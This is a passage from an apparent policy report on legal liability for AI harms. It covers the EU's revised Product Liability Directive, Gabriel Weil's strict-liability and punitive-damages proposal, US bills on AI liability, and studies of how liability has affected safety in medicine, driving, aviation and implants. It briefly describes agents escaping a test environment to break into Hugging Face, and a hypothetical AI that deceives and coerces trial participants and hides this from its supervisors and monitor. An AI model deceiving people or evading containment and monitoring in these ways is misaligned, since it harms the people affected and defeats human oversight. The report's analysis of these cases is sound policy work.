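By contrast, Wan used a product that OpenAI supplied to the public, and her family claims a loss that courts know how to value. A jury can compare ChatGPT's advice with what a careful doctor would have said. Courts have no equally familiar standard for containing 1,200 agents in a test, and might take years to develop one. Iowa's suit could help because it includes a separate count on OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, Bernard and Hendrix report. A ruling on that count would at least address the conduct that led to the break-in.

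### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union has passed legislation that settles several questions American judges are still deciding. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet. The maker of a defective product is liable without proof of carelessness. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and a substantial update after that date can make an older system count as new.

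The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the victim used the property only for work, and the destruction or corruption of data, unless the victim used the data for work. Only people can claim, not companies. A developer owes a victim the same amount even if a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm, but it may owe less if the victim was partly at fault.

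The rules on evidence may help claimants most. A claimant who presents enough facts to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If the product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.

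A further presumption seems designed for cases like those involving AI. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, a claimant need only show that the product was likely defective, or that a defect likely caused the harm, for the court to presume it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, and a company that substantially modifies a product takes on the maker's liability for the modified version. If a business altered an open model, a person harmed by the altered model would therefore know more clearly whom to sue than in the United States.

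Developers keep some important defences. A company isn't liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may limit this defence. A developer could plausibly use this defence for AI behaviour that nobody had seen before. The directive also doesn't treat information as a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's highest court held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. OpenAI could compare a chatbot's medical advice to that column. A claimant would answer that the software generated the advice, so the fault was in the software.

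If someone in Europe died as Wan did after similar advice from a product released under the new rules, the family would have a good chance of overcoming the questions that American courts have focused on. Hugging Face could not use the directive, because it is a company, its losses were business losses, and OpenAI had not put the prototype on the market.

A directive also has to become national law before a victim can rely on it against a private company. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to do this. If a government is late, national courts must read their existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't allow a claim that the law excludes. Protection will therefore vary by country until every state has acted.

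### The proposal that the EU withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, which national law governs. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, if a victim showed that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, the court would have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output.

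The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Industry groups and some governments thought that the revised product rules and the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems before harm occurs, were enough. Supporters of the proposal replied that victims would still have to bring claims not covered by these laws under 27 different national systems.

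Those include most claims for companies' losses, many claims for purely financial losses, and claims against a deployer that used a sound system carelessly. For example, someone wrongly refused a loan by an AI system may have to prove fault and causation under national law without the directive's help, although discrimination and data-protection law might assist her. The withdrawn proposal would have made fault and causation easier to prove but would not have created a new right to compensation, so a business that national law barred from recovering lost income still could not have recovered it.

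## Proposals for strict liability and larger damages

American victims of an AI accident usually have to prove that the developer was careless or that its product was defective. If they win, they can collect for the harm they suffered, but not for worse harm they narrowly escaped. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Gabriel Weil (2024), a law professor at Touro University, would change both rules by making frontier developers strictly liable and requiring them to pay punitive damages after an accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. According to Harvard College (2026), he was still presenting this plan in February 2026, together with compulsory insurance, and he regularly advises legislators. Members of Congress have proposed several other changes, some of which would still require victims to prove fault.

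### Is frontier AI abnormally dangerous?

Weil starts from the premise that AI developers impose risks on outsiders without paying for them. Governments can tax some harms of this kind. A tax works well for carbon dioxide because economists can estimate the damage from an extra ton, while nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. A tax on AI risk would be hard to set because nobody can say with much confidence how much danger one training run adds. But investigators can often trace an AI accident to a particular system afterwards, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face break-in. Weil therefore concludes that liability suits AI better than a tax.

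He next argues that a negligence rule leaves too much of the risk with outsiders. Courts don't normally count "not building the model" as a reasonable precaution, so a developer that adopts every available safeguard can build the model even if a serious danger remains.

American law already imposes strict liability for some dangerous activities. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that someone hit by rubble from a neighbour's blasting, or bitten by a neighbour's pet tiger, can recover damages even if the neighbour was careful. The rule covers uncommon activities that create a large, foreseeable risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has published a model bill that would put frontier AI development in the same category as blasting, storing explosives and handling toxic chemicals.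 The institute also argues that victims can't prove carelessness when a few companies hold the evidence about design and testing.

Whether frontier AI is uncommon depends on how a court describes the activity. A judge would probably find "training frontier models" uncommon, since only a few companies train the most capable ones, but not "offering software," since many businesses write software and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots.

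The evidence that danger remains despite reasonable care is mixed. In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents got out through previously unknown flaws, which supports Weil. But OpenAI had warnings for weeks, so a court could easily decide that ordinary care would have prevented the attack and that negligence law is enough. The argument for strict liability would be stronger if a developer did everything experts recommended and still lost control of a future model.

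The requirement of physical harm also narrows the rule. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon clearly creates a risk of physical harm, but a chatbot that gives bad tax advice does not, and it is doubtful whether stolen credentials and corrupted datasets would count. Even when an activity qualifies, strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. If a truck on its way to a blasting site runs over a cyclist, the cyclist has only an ordinary traffic claim.

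A court could therefore apply the existing rule to a dangerous experiment inside a developer's own laboratory with little change. It would have to extend the rule further to cover a model that other people were already using, because courts typically stop applying the rule once a dangerous object has left its maker's control. Weil would rather have a legislature settle these questions, because judges can announce a rule only when a case reaches them, perhaps years after the decisions it should have influenced.

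### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

Strict liability alone doesn't solve the problem of judgment-proof companies. Weil writes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which no one could pay compensation. A court can make a developer pay for that risk only by collecting the money earlier, after a smaller accident that the company can afford.

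Weil illustrates this with an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors and the weaker AI that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, who each lose $100,000, and the developer can easily pay the $10 million. But the people who deployed the system evidently didn't know it would deceive them, so they couldn't have been confident it would stop at one drug trial. A system with larger goals might have behaved well until it could do far more damage.

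If a jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost is $2 billion. Weil would divide this sum among the 100 participants, awarding each $20 million in punitive damages.

This example leaves out a step. The developer pays the $2 billion only if the smaller accident happens and someone wins a lawsuit over it. If a deployment like this had a 10% chance of producing such an accident, the developer would expect to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk. To make it pay for the whole risk on average, the court has to divide by the probability of the accident:

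extra award = (probability of the catastrophe × its cost) ÷ probability of the compensable accident

The ordinary damages multiplier uses the same division to make up for victims who never recover damages. In the table, each deployment has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, and every victim of the smaller accident sues and wins.

| Cost of the catastrophe | Expected cost | Chance of a compensable accident | Extra award |
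|---|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | $10 million | 1% | $1 billion |
| $10 trillion | $10 million | 0.01% | $100 billion |
| 8 billion deaths at $10 million each ($80 quadrillion) | $80 billion | 1% | $8 trillion |

The $1 billion award in the top row is large, but the biggest developers, at least, could pay it. It is also fairly intuitive, since there would be one catastrophe for every 10,000 accidents of this kind, so each accident carries a ten-thousandth of $10 trillion. Weil's $2 billion would be right by the same reasoning if 0.2% were the share of such accidents that turn into catastrophes, rather than the chance of a catastrophe from each deployment. Lawyers would have to make clear to a jury which probability they meant.

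No developer could pay $8 trillion. Anthropic was briefly worth a little over $2 trillion on its first day of trading, so even if a court took the whole company, the expected payment would be 1% of $2 trillion, or $20 billion, a quarter of the expected cost. That would still be a much stronger incentive than developers have now. But once the award exceeds everything the company owns, making a model more dangerous doesn't increase the expected payment. With these figures, the award reaches that limit when the chance of extinction is one in four million, so a developer would face no more in expected damages for a model with a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing everyone.

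### Can a jury estimate the risk?

If the jury in the first row of the table had put the chance of catastrophe at one in 100,000 instead of one in a million, the award would have been $10 billion. Honest experts could disagree by more than a factor of ten. Weil calls the estimate a "formidable epistemic challenge", but he argues that anyone who regulates AI or pays for safety research also relies on an estimate of the risk, even if nobody writes it down. He adds that a jury has an advantage over a regulator because it has seen how the system failed.

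The comparison with regulators is only partly convincing, because a regulator can often work from a much rougher estimate. Suppose a $1 million precaution would halve the risk of the $10 trillion catastrophe. It is worth requiring if the original risk is above one in five million, so experts who put the risk at one in a million would recommend the same rule as those who put it at one in a thousand, but the punitive award would be a thousand times larger on the second estimate. Weil's point about timing is more convincing, although people who have just heard about a frightening accident may also exaggerate how close it came to disaster. A legislature could reduce the guesswork with a fixed scale of awards based on facts a jury can establish, such as whether the system escaped from its test environment or deceived the people watching it.

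### Small accidents that a company can suppress

A developer that fears billion-dollar awards will try to avoid the accidents that lead to them, but this helps only if the same work also makes a catastrophe less likely. In the example with the $1 billion award, suppose the developer could spend $1 million on a filter that halves the chance of the small accident and does nothing about the catastrophe. If courts keep the award at $1 billion, the developer's expected payment falls from $10 million to $5 million, a net gain of $4 million after the cost of the filter. The public would face the same risk of catastrophe, with fewer small accidents to warn of it.

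In theory, the division in the formula prevents this. The filter lowers the chance of the small accident from 1% to 0.5%, so the award should double to $2 billion, leaving the developer's expected punitive damages unchanged. But a court would need to know about the filter and its effect to make this adjustment.

Weil accepts that companies could have strong reasons to eliminate warning shots without much reducing the larger danger. He would therefore allow the punitive award only to the extent that the most cost-effective way to further reduce the smaller harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. He calls the strength of this connection "elasticity". It is high for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, because better containment of agents would make both that and a much larger cyberattack less likely. A rule against writing schedules for stopping epilepsy drugs might have saved Bowen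 Wan, but it would hardly affect the chance of a global catastrophe. Her parents could seek ordinary damages, and perhaps punitive damages on the usual grounds, but not Weil's extra award.

This restriction makes the proposal more sensible but harder to apply. The court would have to estimate the two probabilities and how precautions the developer never took would have changed each one. Like the ordinary multiplier, the extra award gives developers more reason to hide an accident, so the proposal would work better alongside a duty to report incidents.

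### Catastrophes without a warning

The plan depends on small accidents happening before large ones, because without a small accident there is no lawsuit in which to make the award. Weil concedes that if developers and their insurers are confident that no small accident will occur, they may rationally accept too much catastrophic risk. The formula is a problem even when a small accident is possible but very unlikely, since a chance of one in 10,000 already produces an award of $100 billion.

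Weil sees no strong reason to expect this problem, and the events of 2026 give him some support on escaping agents. METR's 44 documented cases and the warnings at OpenAI suggest that badly controlled agents get into minor trouble first. These events are much weaker evidence about biological weapons, since the first successful attack with a model's help might also be the worst, and weak evidence about a system capable enough to behave well whenever people are watching. For such dangers, a board or regulator would have to act on test results, because there might be nothing to sue over until it was too late.

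### Punishment without serious fault

Courts traditionally award punitive damages for malice or recklessness. Weil's plan would impose them on developers that were merely negligent, or that were strictly liable despite taking reasonable care. He argues that punitive damages are meant to deter, and that requiring malice serves this purpose badly. Either state courts or legislators could drop the requirement.

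The constitutional guarantee of due process is harder to avoid, because a statute couldn't simply remove it. It makes judges reluctant to approve punitive damages many times larger than the victim's loss. The punitive award was about 37 times the compensation in the bedbug case and would be 200 times in Weil's clinical trial example. Weil notes that some precedents support high multiples, but a developer would certainly appeal, and the higher court might well reduce the award to a sum that no longer reflected the catastrophic risk.

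Paying $20 million to someone who lost $100,000 may also seem unfair. Deterrence doesn't depend on who receives the money, so a legislature could send most of it to the state or to safety research, but victims still need a reason to sue. Hugging Face's chief executive chose not to. If he had made the same choice under Weil's plan, OpenAI would have paid nothing extra unless other victims brought claims, although the prospect of a billion dollars might have persuaded him to sue.

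### The cost to useful development

Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that strict liability would hold back innovation. Weil replies that a properly applied rule discourages a project only when its risks exceed its expected benefits. If developers create benefits they can't charge for, he argues, the government should subsidise those benefits directly, as Congress already does with billions of dollars in grants and tax credits. Letting developers impose risks on strangers without liability is, he says, a poorly targeted subsidy, since it helps the dangerous projects most.

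He also argues that regulation would hold back innovation at least as much as liability would for the same improvement in safety. Some of a regulator's rules would be too strict and others too lax, and companies would have little reason to look for safeguards that the rules didn't mention.

Much depends on the phrase "properly applied". Suppose a release would earn $50 million and its true catastrophic risk has an expected cost of $10 million, so it is worth making. If the developer thinks a jury will overestimate the risk tenfold, it expects to pay $100 million and cancels the release. A tenfold underestimate would lead developers to make some releases that society shouldn't want. Developers might also reasonably doubt that Congress would pass the matching subsidy at the same time as the liability. The objection is weakest where a developer can greatly reduce the danger at little cost, because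 the threat of a large award would then mostly lead it to take the precaution and still release the model.

Liability also can't address some harms, however large the damages, and Weil lists several examples. A developer could move to a country that doesn't enforce American judgments, and a treaty to prevent this may not be feasible. A government might take over the most powerful AI projects. An AI company may be unable to defend itself against another country's hackers, however much it expects to pay in damages. Election interference may give no one grounds to sue. A court also wouldn't hold Meta liable if it published a model, Chinese developers learned from it, OpenAI hurried to stay ahead of them, and OpenAI's next model then caused an accident.

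He would use regulation, subsidies and international agreements to fill these gaps. He and van der Merwe and colleagues therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both want liability and regulation, but he would rely mainly on liability and they would rely mainly on regulation.

### What the bills would change

The proposals in Congress differ considerably in how much a victim would have to prove. The table compares them with the Future of Life Institute's model bill, which is closest to Weil's view of strict liability.

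| Proposal | Who pays, and for what | Standard | Who may sue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, for harm from AI products; deployers that modify or misuse them | Reasonable care for some claims, strict liability for others | Individuals, groups of victims, US and state attorneys general | Introduced in the Senate, September 2025 |
| Trump America AI Act (Blackburn) | Developers, for physical, financial and other harm; some deployers | Negligence, strict liability and broken warranties | Injured claimants | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
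| AI Agent Accountability Act (Hawley-Murphy) | Developers and operators, for hacking by AI agents | Missing reasonable safeguards, or recklessness | Attorneys general, to block violations; probably victims too | Announced 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (Trahan) | Developers, for harm by their agents | Meant to make victims' claims easier | People harmed | Discussion draft, 7 October 2026 |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Frontier developers, for harm from an abnormally dangerous activity | Strict liability | Victims | Model text, July 2026 |

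Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September 2025, and it was referred to the Judiciary Committee (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025). It would treat AI systems as products, which would settle the question that Judge Conway answered only in part in the Garcia case. Victims could sue developers for defective design, failure to warn and broken promises about a product, and could also bring a strict liability claim (Barnes & Thornburg, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, 2025). A deployer that modified or misused the system could also be liable, but it could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer was available and able to pay. Victims could therefore still seek damages from such a deployer if the developer went bankrupt, as Character did.

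According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the act would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier. That could help families who haven't yet sued, though it can't change developers' past decisions. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes that states could keep or pass stronger protections that fit the act's principles. The federal standard would therefore mostly set a minimum.

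Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft has similar core provisions but is much larger, at nearly 300 pages. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", a claimant wouldn't have to show that a reasonable alternative existed, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). The draft covers financial harm, reputational injury and psychological anguish as well as physical injury and property damage. If Congress kept financial harm in the bill, a shop that lost income because of an AI agent might have a claim that the economic loss rule now prevents. If the developer and deployer both contributed to the harm, the victim could collect the full amount from either. The draft would also repeal Section 230 two years after the bill's enactment.

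Hawley's other proposal, the AI Agent Accountability Act, which he announced with Senator Chris Murphy, bases liability on fault. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he introduced it with the slogan "if you break it, you pay for it", which sounds like strict liability. Under the terms MeriTalk reports, someone who knowingly runs an agent would be liable if the agent recklessly caused hacking damage. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack, so a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing under the bill, however much damage its agents did.

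The Hawley-Murphy bill would still change the law considerably. The existing federal statute lets a victim with at least $5,000 in losses sue a hacker, but it generally requires intentional conduct, as Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains. Under the bill, OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that the agents in its July evaluation might be able to hack, since it was testing their ability to do so. The dispute would be over whether its isolated test environment and its response to the alerts were reasonable. Such a case would be close to an ordinary negligence case, except that the bill adds criminal liability, and Murphy wants heads of AI companies to risk prison.

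Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act targets harm done by developers' agents, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue the developers. Product liability helps third parties such as Hugging Face the least.

The sponsors of the AI LEAD Act and the Hawley-Murphy bill talk about paying for damage that AI has done, while Weil proposes paying for a catastrophe that it only risked. A fault-based bill would also leave the problem of safety research largely unsolved, because a developer could comply by using established safeguards.

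### Developers, the White House and the critics

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it wants to work with Hawley and others on federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but that statement doesn't commit it to any rule on who should pay for harm. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would require frontier developers to test their models, publish the findings and accept independent evaluation. With a judge's approval, the government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The draft would also override certain state laws, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The testing and blocking measures apply before harm occurs, so they could complement a liability rule but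 would not give victims what the liability bills offer.

Developers' contracts are another indication of what they want. Dickinson Wright describes new commercial terms from one of the largest providers of AI agents that make the business customer "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. The Future of Life Institute objects that developers use such terms to push liability onto smaller companies. The terms can't stop someone who never agreed to them from suing the developer, but they may determine who ultimately pays. Blackburn's draft would make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability, and the AI LEAD Act has a section on the same problem.

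President Trump has repeatedly rejected more AI regulation, arguing that it could slow American technology. He prefers the voluntary commitments that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026, which he called "morally binding". That month, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told a House committee that the "best way to guarantee safety" is to hold AI's creators liable for what they build, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. The two positions are compatible because courts can apply existing liability law without a new regulator. But Bessent was arguing against exemptions for AI companies, which falls well short of endorsing strict liability.

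Critics of wider liability mostly worry about growth and competition. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, warns that the AI LEAD Act and another Hawley bill would set American AI and the economy back. At the September 2026 hearing, the Republican senators Joni Ernst and Rick Scott stressed the need to stay ahead of China. Their concern is strongest against a rule that binds only American companies. The AI LEAD Act partly addresses it by requiring foreign developers, before they offer a system in the United States, to name an American agent who can receive lawsuits. A victim who won a suit against a foreign developer would still have to find assets to collect from.

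At the same hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, and also argued that existing tort law is flexible enough to support some claims. Congress had passed none of these proposals by the start of December 2026, and any that it doesn't pass before its term ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. Trahan and Murphy will then be in the majority party, but Trump can still veto what Congress passes.

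## What liability has done to safety in other sectors

The proposals for strict liability and larger damages assume that people who expect to pay for harm take more care. Lawmakers have often changed how much doctors, drivers and manufacturers must pay, so economists can check what happened to safety afterwards. Because hospitals and cars also become safer for other reasons, most researchers compare places that changed the law with similar places that didn't. Suppose injuries rise by 3% in states that weaken liability and fall by 2% in similar states that leave the law alone. The estimated effect of weakening liability is then an increase in injuries of about 5%, provided injuries would otherwise have changed by the same percentage in both groups.

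### Damage caps and hospital safety

A patient who wins a malpractice suit can recover lost wages and medical bills, plus a sum for pain and suffering. Between 2003 and 2005, five American states capped that last sum, so careless doctors and hospitals could expect to pay less. In *The deterrent effect of tort law*, Zabinski and Black (2022) studied how the caps affected preventable harm in hospitals. They used the Patient Safety Indicators, a US government agency's measures of harmful events that good care can often prevent, such as some infections and surgical injuries.

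Patient safety generally fell in the five states after the caps, compared with control states, according to the abstract of an earlier draft on Public Citizen's blog. Certain non-fatal events became more common. Deaths did not rise, Relias Media reports. Both findings can be right, because many patients who die in hospital would have died even with excellent care, so deaths are an imprecise measure of carelessness.

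Five states is a small sample, though, and their legislatures did not adopt caps at random. If something else made hospitals in those states less safe at about the same time, the caps would wrongly appear to be the cause. The indicators also come from hospitals' billing records, so a hospital that starts recording complications more carefully can appear to have become more dangerous.

### Patients who could not sue

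The US Military Health System provides a different test. Service members on active duty could not sue over negligent care in a military hospital, but their spouses and children could. Both groups could sue over care in a civilian hospital. When the military closed a base hospital, service members who moved to civilian care gained the right to sue, while family members who made the same move already had it. Frakes and Gruber (2019) used these differences to estimate how doctors behave when a patient cannot sue.

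*Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity* found "suggestive evidence" that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Much of the difference seems to come from fewer diagnostic tests, a co-author said in the interview *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*. Doctors practise defensive medicine when they order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The study suggests that some of the extra care that liability produces does patients little good.

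Liability may have a larger effect elsewhere than in military hospitals. A family member who sues over care in a military hospital sues the federal government, not the doctor, so the doctor has less to fear even from patients who can sue. Most service members are also young and fit, so a missed test is less likely to harm them than an elderly patient.

A study can find no measurable harm from weaker liability even when there is some. In a hypothetical example, a preventable injury affects 2% of patients, and weaker liability raises this to 2.1%. That is one more injury for every thousand patients, which would matter a great deal across a country. But researchers would need about 315,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

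### Why the medical studies disagree

In *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, a 2020 review in the medical journal JAMA, Mello and colleagues wrote that in many studies a higher risk of liability is "not significantly associated" with better care (quoted in *Medical errors, medical negligence and defensive medicine*). They acknowledge that this research compares places with more and less liability, so it can't show how good care would be with none. Frakes and Jena used decades of American hospital and survey data in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* and estimate that liability plays "at most a modest role" in improving care. A reviewer of Zabinski and Black's draft for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend research, called the evidence on whether tort law deters "maddeningly inconclusive".

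Part of the disagreement comes from the outcomes that researchers choose to measure. Lawsuits might make nurses check for infections more often without changing how many heart patients survive. Researchers could then reach opposite conclusions about whether liability works, depending on whether they studied infections or heart attacks.

Tort reforms also differ in their effects. A cap reduces the largest awards but leaves most of the threat of a lawsuit in place. Other reforms stop a patient from collecting the whole award from the richest defendant, which could make a doctor more careful if the hospital used to pay for his mistakes. A study that treats every "tort reform" as a reduction in liability would mix these effects. Malpractice insurance further weakens the effect of liability on doctors, because the insurer pays most claims and a doctor's premium may hardly change after one mistake.

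Liability can also improve care for some patients and worsen it for others. A 2022 study of broken upper arms, *What are the health consequences associated with differences in medical malpractice liability*, compared surgery in states with lower and higher liability pressure. In the lower-liability states, each percentage-point increase in the surgery rate came with a 0.32-point increase in successful treatment and a 0.21-point increase in deaths. Surgeons who were less afraid of lawsuits may have operated on more people who benefited and more who were too frail. The study doesn't prove that liability caused the difference, but it shows how a single average could hide both effects.

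Zabinski and Black provide the best evidence here that liability prevents harm, because they measured errors that a careful hospital can avoid. Their result doesn't settle the question, because many other studies found no such effect.

### No-fault laws and road deaths

Under ordinary tort law, a careless driver must pay for the injuries she causes. In 1971 Massachusetts became the first American state to adopt a no-fault system, which limits lawsuits between drivers and requires each driver's own insurer to pay for her injuries, no matter who caused the crash. Sixteen states had such a system by 1975. Most still allowed a lawsuit if the injury was serious enough or cost more than a set amount.

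Earlier studies of no-fault laws reached conflicting results. One found more deaths, a reanalysis with more years of data found fewer, and two others found no significant effect. Almost all the no-fault states had started requiring drivers to buy insurance at the same time, and none of these studies separated the two changes. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, separated them by comparing no-fault states with states that required insurance but kept ordinary lawsuits. They used data from 1970 to 1998 and controlled for permanent differences between states and nationwide changes from year to year.

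One study estimates that limiting drivers' liability raised road deaths by about 6%. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 3% to 9%. Deaths also rose more where the law made it harder to sue, as one would expect if lawsuits had been deterring careless driving.

The result is weaker in the years closest to the legal change, where other explanations are easier to exclude. When Cohen and Dehejia used only the four years around each new law, the estimate fell to less than a third of its original size and was no longer statistically significant. That test used fewer than half as many observations, so it might have missed a real effect. Legislatures might also have adopted no-fault laws because they expected more accidents, although recent changes in road deaths did not predict which states would adopt them.

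The study also found that insurance can make drivers less careful. Each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers led to about 2% more deaths, probably because newly insured drivers had less to lose from an accident. *On the Road Again*, a later study of American states from 1982 to 2006, found higher death rates in those that raised the minimum amount of insurance drivers had to buy.

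Liability's effect on drivers is somewhat surprising, since drivers already risk dying in a bad crash. An AI developer's staff are usually in no physical danger from an escaped agent, so liability could matter more to them. But a driver can immediately take more care by slowing down, while a developer may not know which precautions would work.

### Small aircraft and their pilots

Before 1994, a maker of small aircraft could face a lawsuit over a plane it had built decades earlier. That year, Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended most product liability claims for planes with fewer than 20 seats once they were more than 18 years old. About two-thirds of small planes were already past that limit. In 1997, Cessna's chief lawyer estimated that the number of new suits per year had fallen by more than half.

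Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, studied how pilots and owners responded. Victims who can recover damages have less reason to take care, so protecting the manufacturer from liability should make pilots more careful. This effect is usually hard to isolate, because the manufacturer may become less careful at the same time. But a company that built a plane 18 years ago can't change its design decisions, so any sudden change in the accident rate at that age probably comes from the people who fly and maintain the plane.

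Helland and Tabarrok compared planes over 18 years old with younger ones, before and after the law, allowing for model, year of manufacture and the normal effects of age. The annual chance of an accident fell by about 11%, from 0.74% to roughly 0.66%. Among planes that reached the age limit after 1994, they found a fall of nearly 12%. They calculate that an 11% fall from 1993 accident levels would mean about 150 fewer accidents and 58 fewer deaths. A later version of the paper put the decline at 13.6%, according to Mother Jones' *The Odd Case of Liability and Small Airplanes* (2013).

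They checked the result in several ways. When they pretended that Congress had passed the law in 1987, they found no significant effect, which suggests that a plane's turning 18 made no difference before the actual law. A narrower comparison between planes aged 17 and 19 gave a similar estimate, a fall of about 15%, but this was not statistically significant.

Owners of the exempted planes retired them sooner, and the share of planes in active use fell by about 5%. The share of flying done at night, when accidents are more often fatal, fell by about two-thirds. Pilots were also more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. The gain in safety therefore came partly from less flying, which was a loss for people who enjoyed or needed those flights.

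The pilots' behaviour has another possible explanation. AVweb's *GARA* notes that the law shifted much of the exposure to lawsuits from manufacturers to pilots, mechanics, owners and parts makers. An owner may have become more careful because she could no longer sue Cessna, or because her passengers were now more likely to sue her. If the second explanation is right, owners' liability also contributed to the fall in accidents.

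The study can't show whether manufacturers design new planes less carefully when they know their liability will end after 18 years. It also can't support a general exemption for AI developers, who keep changing their models and can often add safeguards after release. It suggests that a business might supervise an AI agent more closely if it couldn't make the developer pay for any harm. This would help only where the business can control the danger. A pilot can cancel a night flight, but Hugging Face couldn't control how OpenAI ran its test. It was more like someone on the ground beneath a plane, and the 1994 law still lets people who were not aboard sue the manufacturer. The law also allows suits if the manufacturer concealed information from the aviation regulator.

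### When liability reached the suppliers of implants

Liability can also stop companies from making useful products. In the 1980s the American company Vitek made the leading artificial jaw joint. Its implants began to break apart in patients, and the many lawsuits that followed bankrupted it in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, a huge chemical company that had supplied a plastic for the implants. Each implant contained only five cents' worth of the plastic, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars from them in total. It faced 651 lawsuits involving 1,605 patients and spouses. It won every case that went to trial, but this took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

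DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In a survey from the period, about 60% of suppliers said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Makers of pacemakers and heart valves, who had nothing to do with Vitek, struggled to find materials.

Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants because lawsuits over those products could have directly reduced demand for them. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. The decline was much smaller among foreign companies, which had easier access to foreign suppliers, so it is less likely that patients and doctors had lost interest in implants. DuPont and the other suppliers did not cut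 back on patenting plastics, because implants had never been an important market for them.

Their theoretical model explains why suppliers left instead of raising prices. Suppose 100 implant makers each want one unit of plastic, the most they would pay ranges evenly from $0 to $100, and the plastic costs almost nothing to produce. Without legal risk, the supplier earns the most by charging $50 and selling to 50 of them. If each sale adds $40 in expected legal costs, its best price is $70, and only 30 buy. If the legal costs reach $100 per sale, no buyer would pay more than that, so the supplier leaves the market.

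This case is an exception to Tsoy's argument that moving liability between a developer and its business customers doesn't matter because they can adjust their fees. DuPont's customers could have promised to cover its legal costs, and some suppliers demanded such promises. But a small company's promise is worth little if the company goes bankrupt, and contracting with many small buyers cost too much relative to the suppliers' profits.

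In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants. Implant patents gradually recovered four or five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the lost devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, which excludes any injuries that unsafe devices would have caused. Patents are only a rough measure of innovation, and a single episode can't show how often liability reduces innovation.

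Galasso and Luo think something similar could happen in AI, where harms are hard to predict and a large claim would bankrupt many start-ups. A developer might refuse to let a start-up use its model for medical advice if it earned little from the customer and could be sued for millions. But DuPont sold a general material and left safety testing to the implant makers, whereas an AI developer trains the model's behaviour. The 1998 exemption is therefore a reasonable precedent for companies that sell chips or electricity, but a much weaker one for AI developers.

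### Lawsuits against the makers themselves

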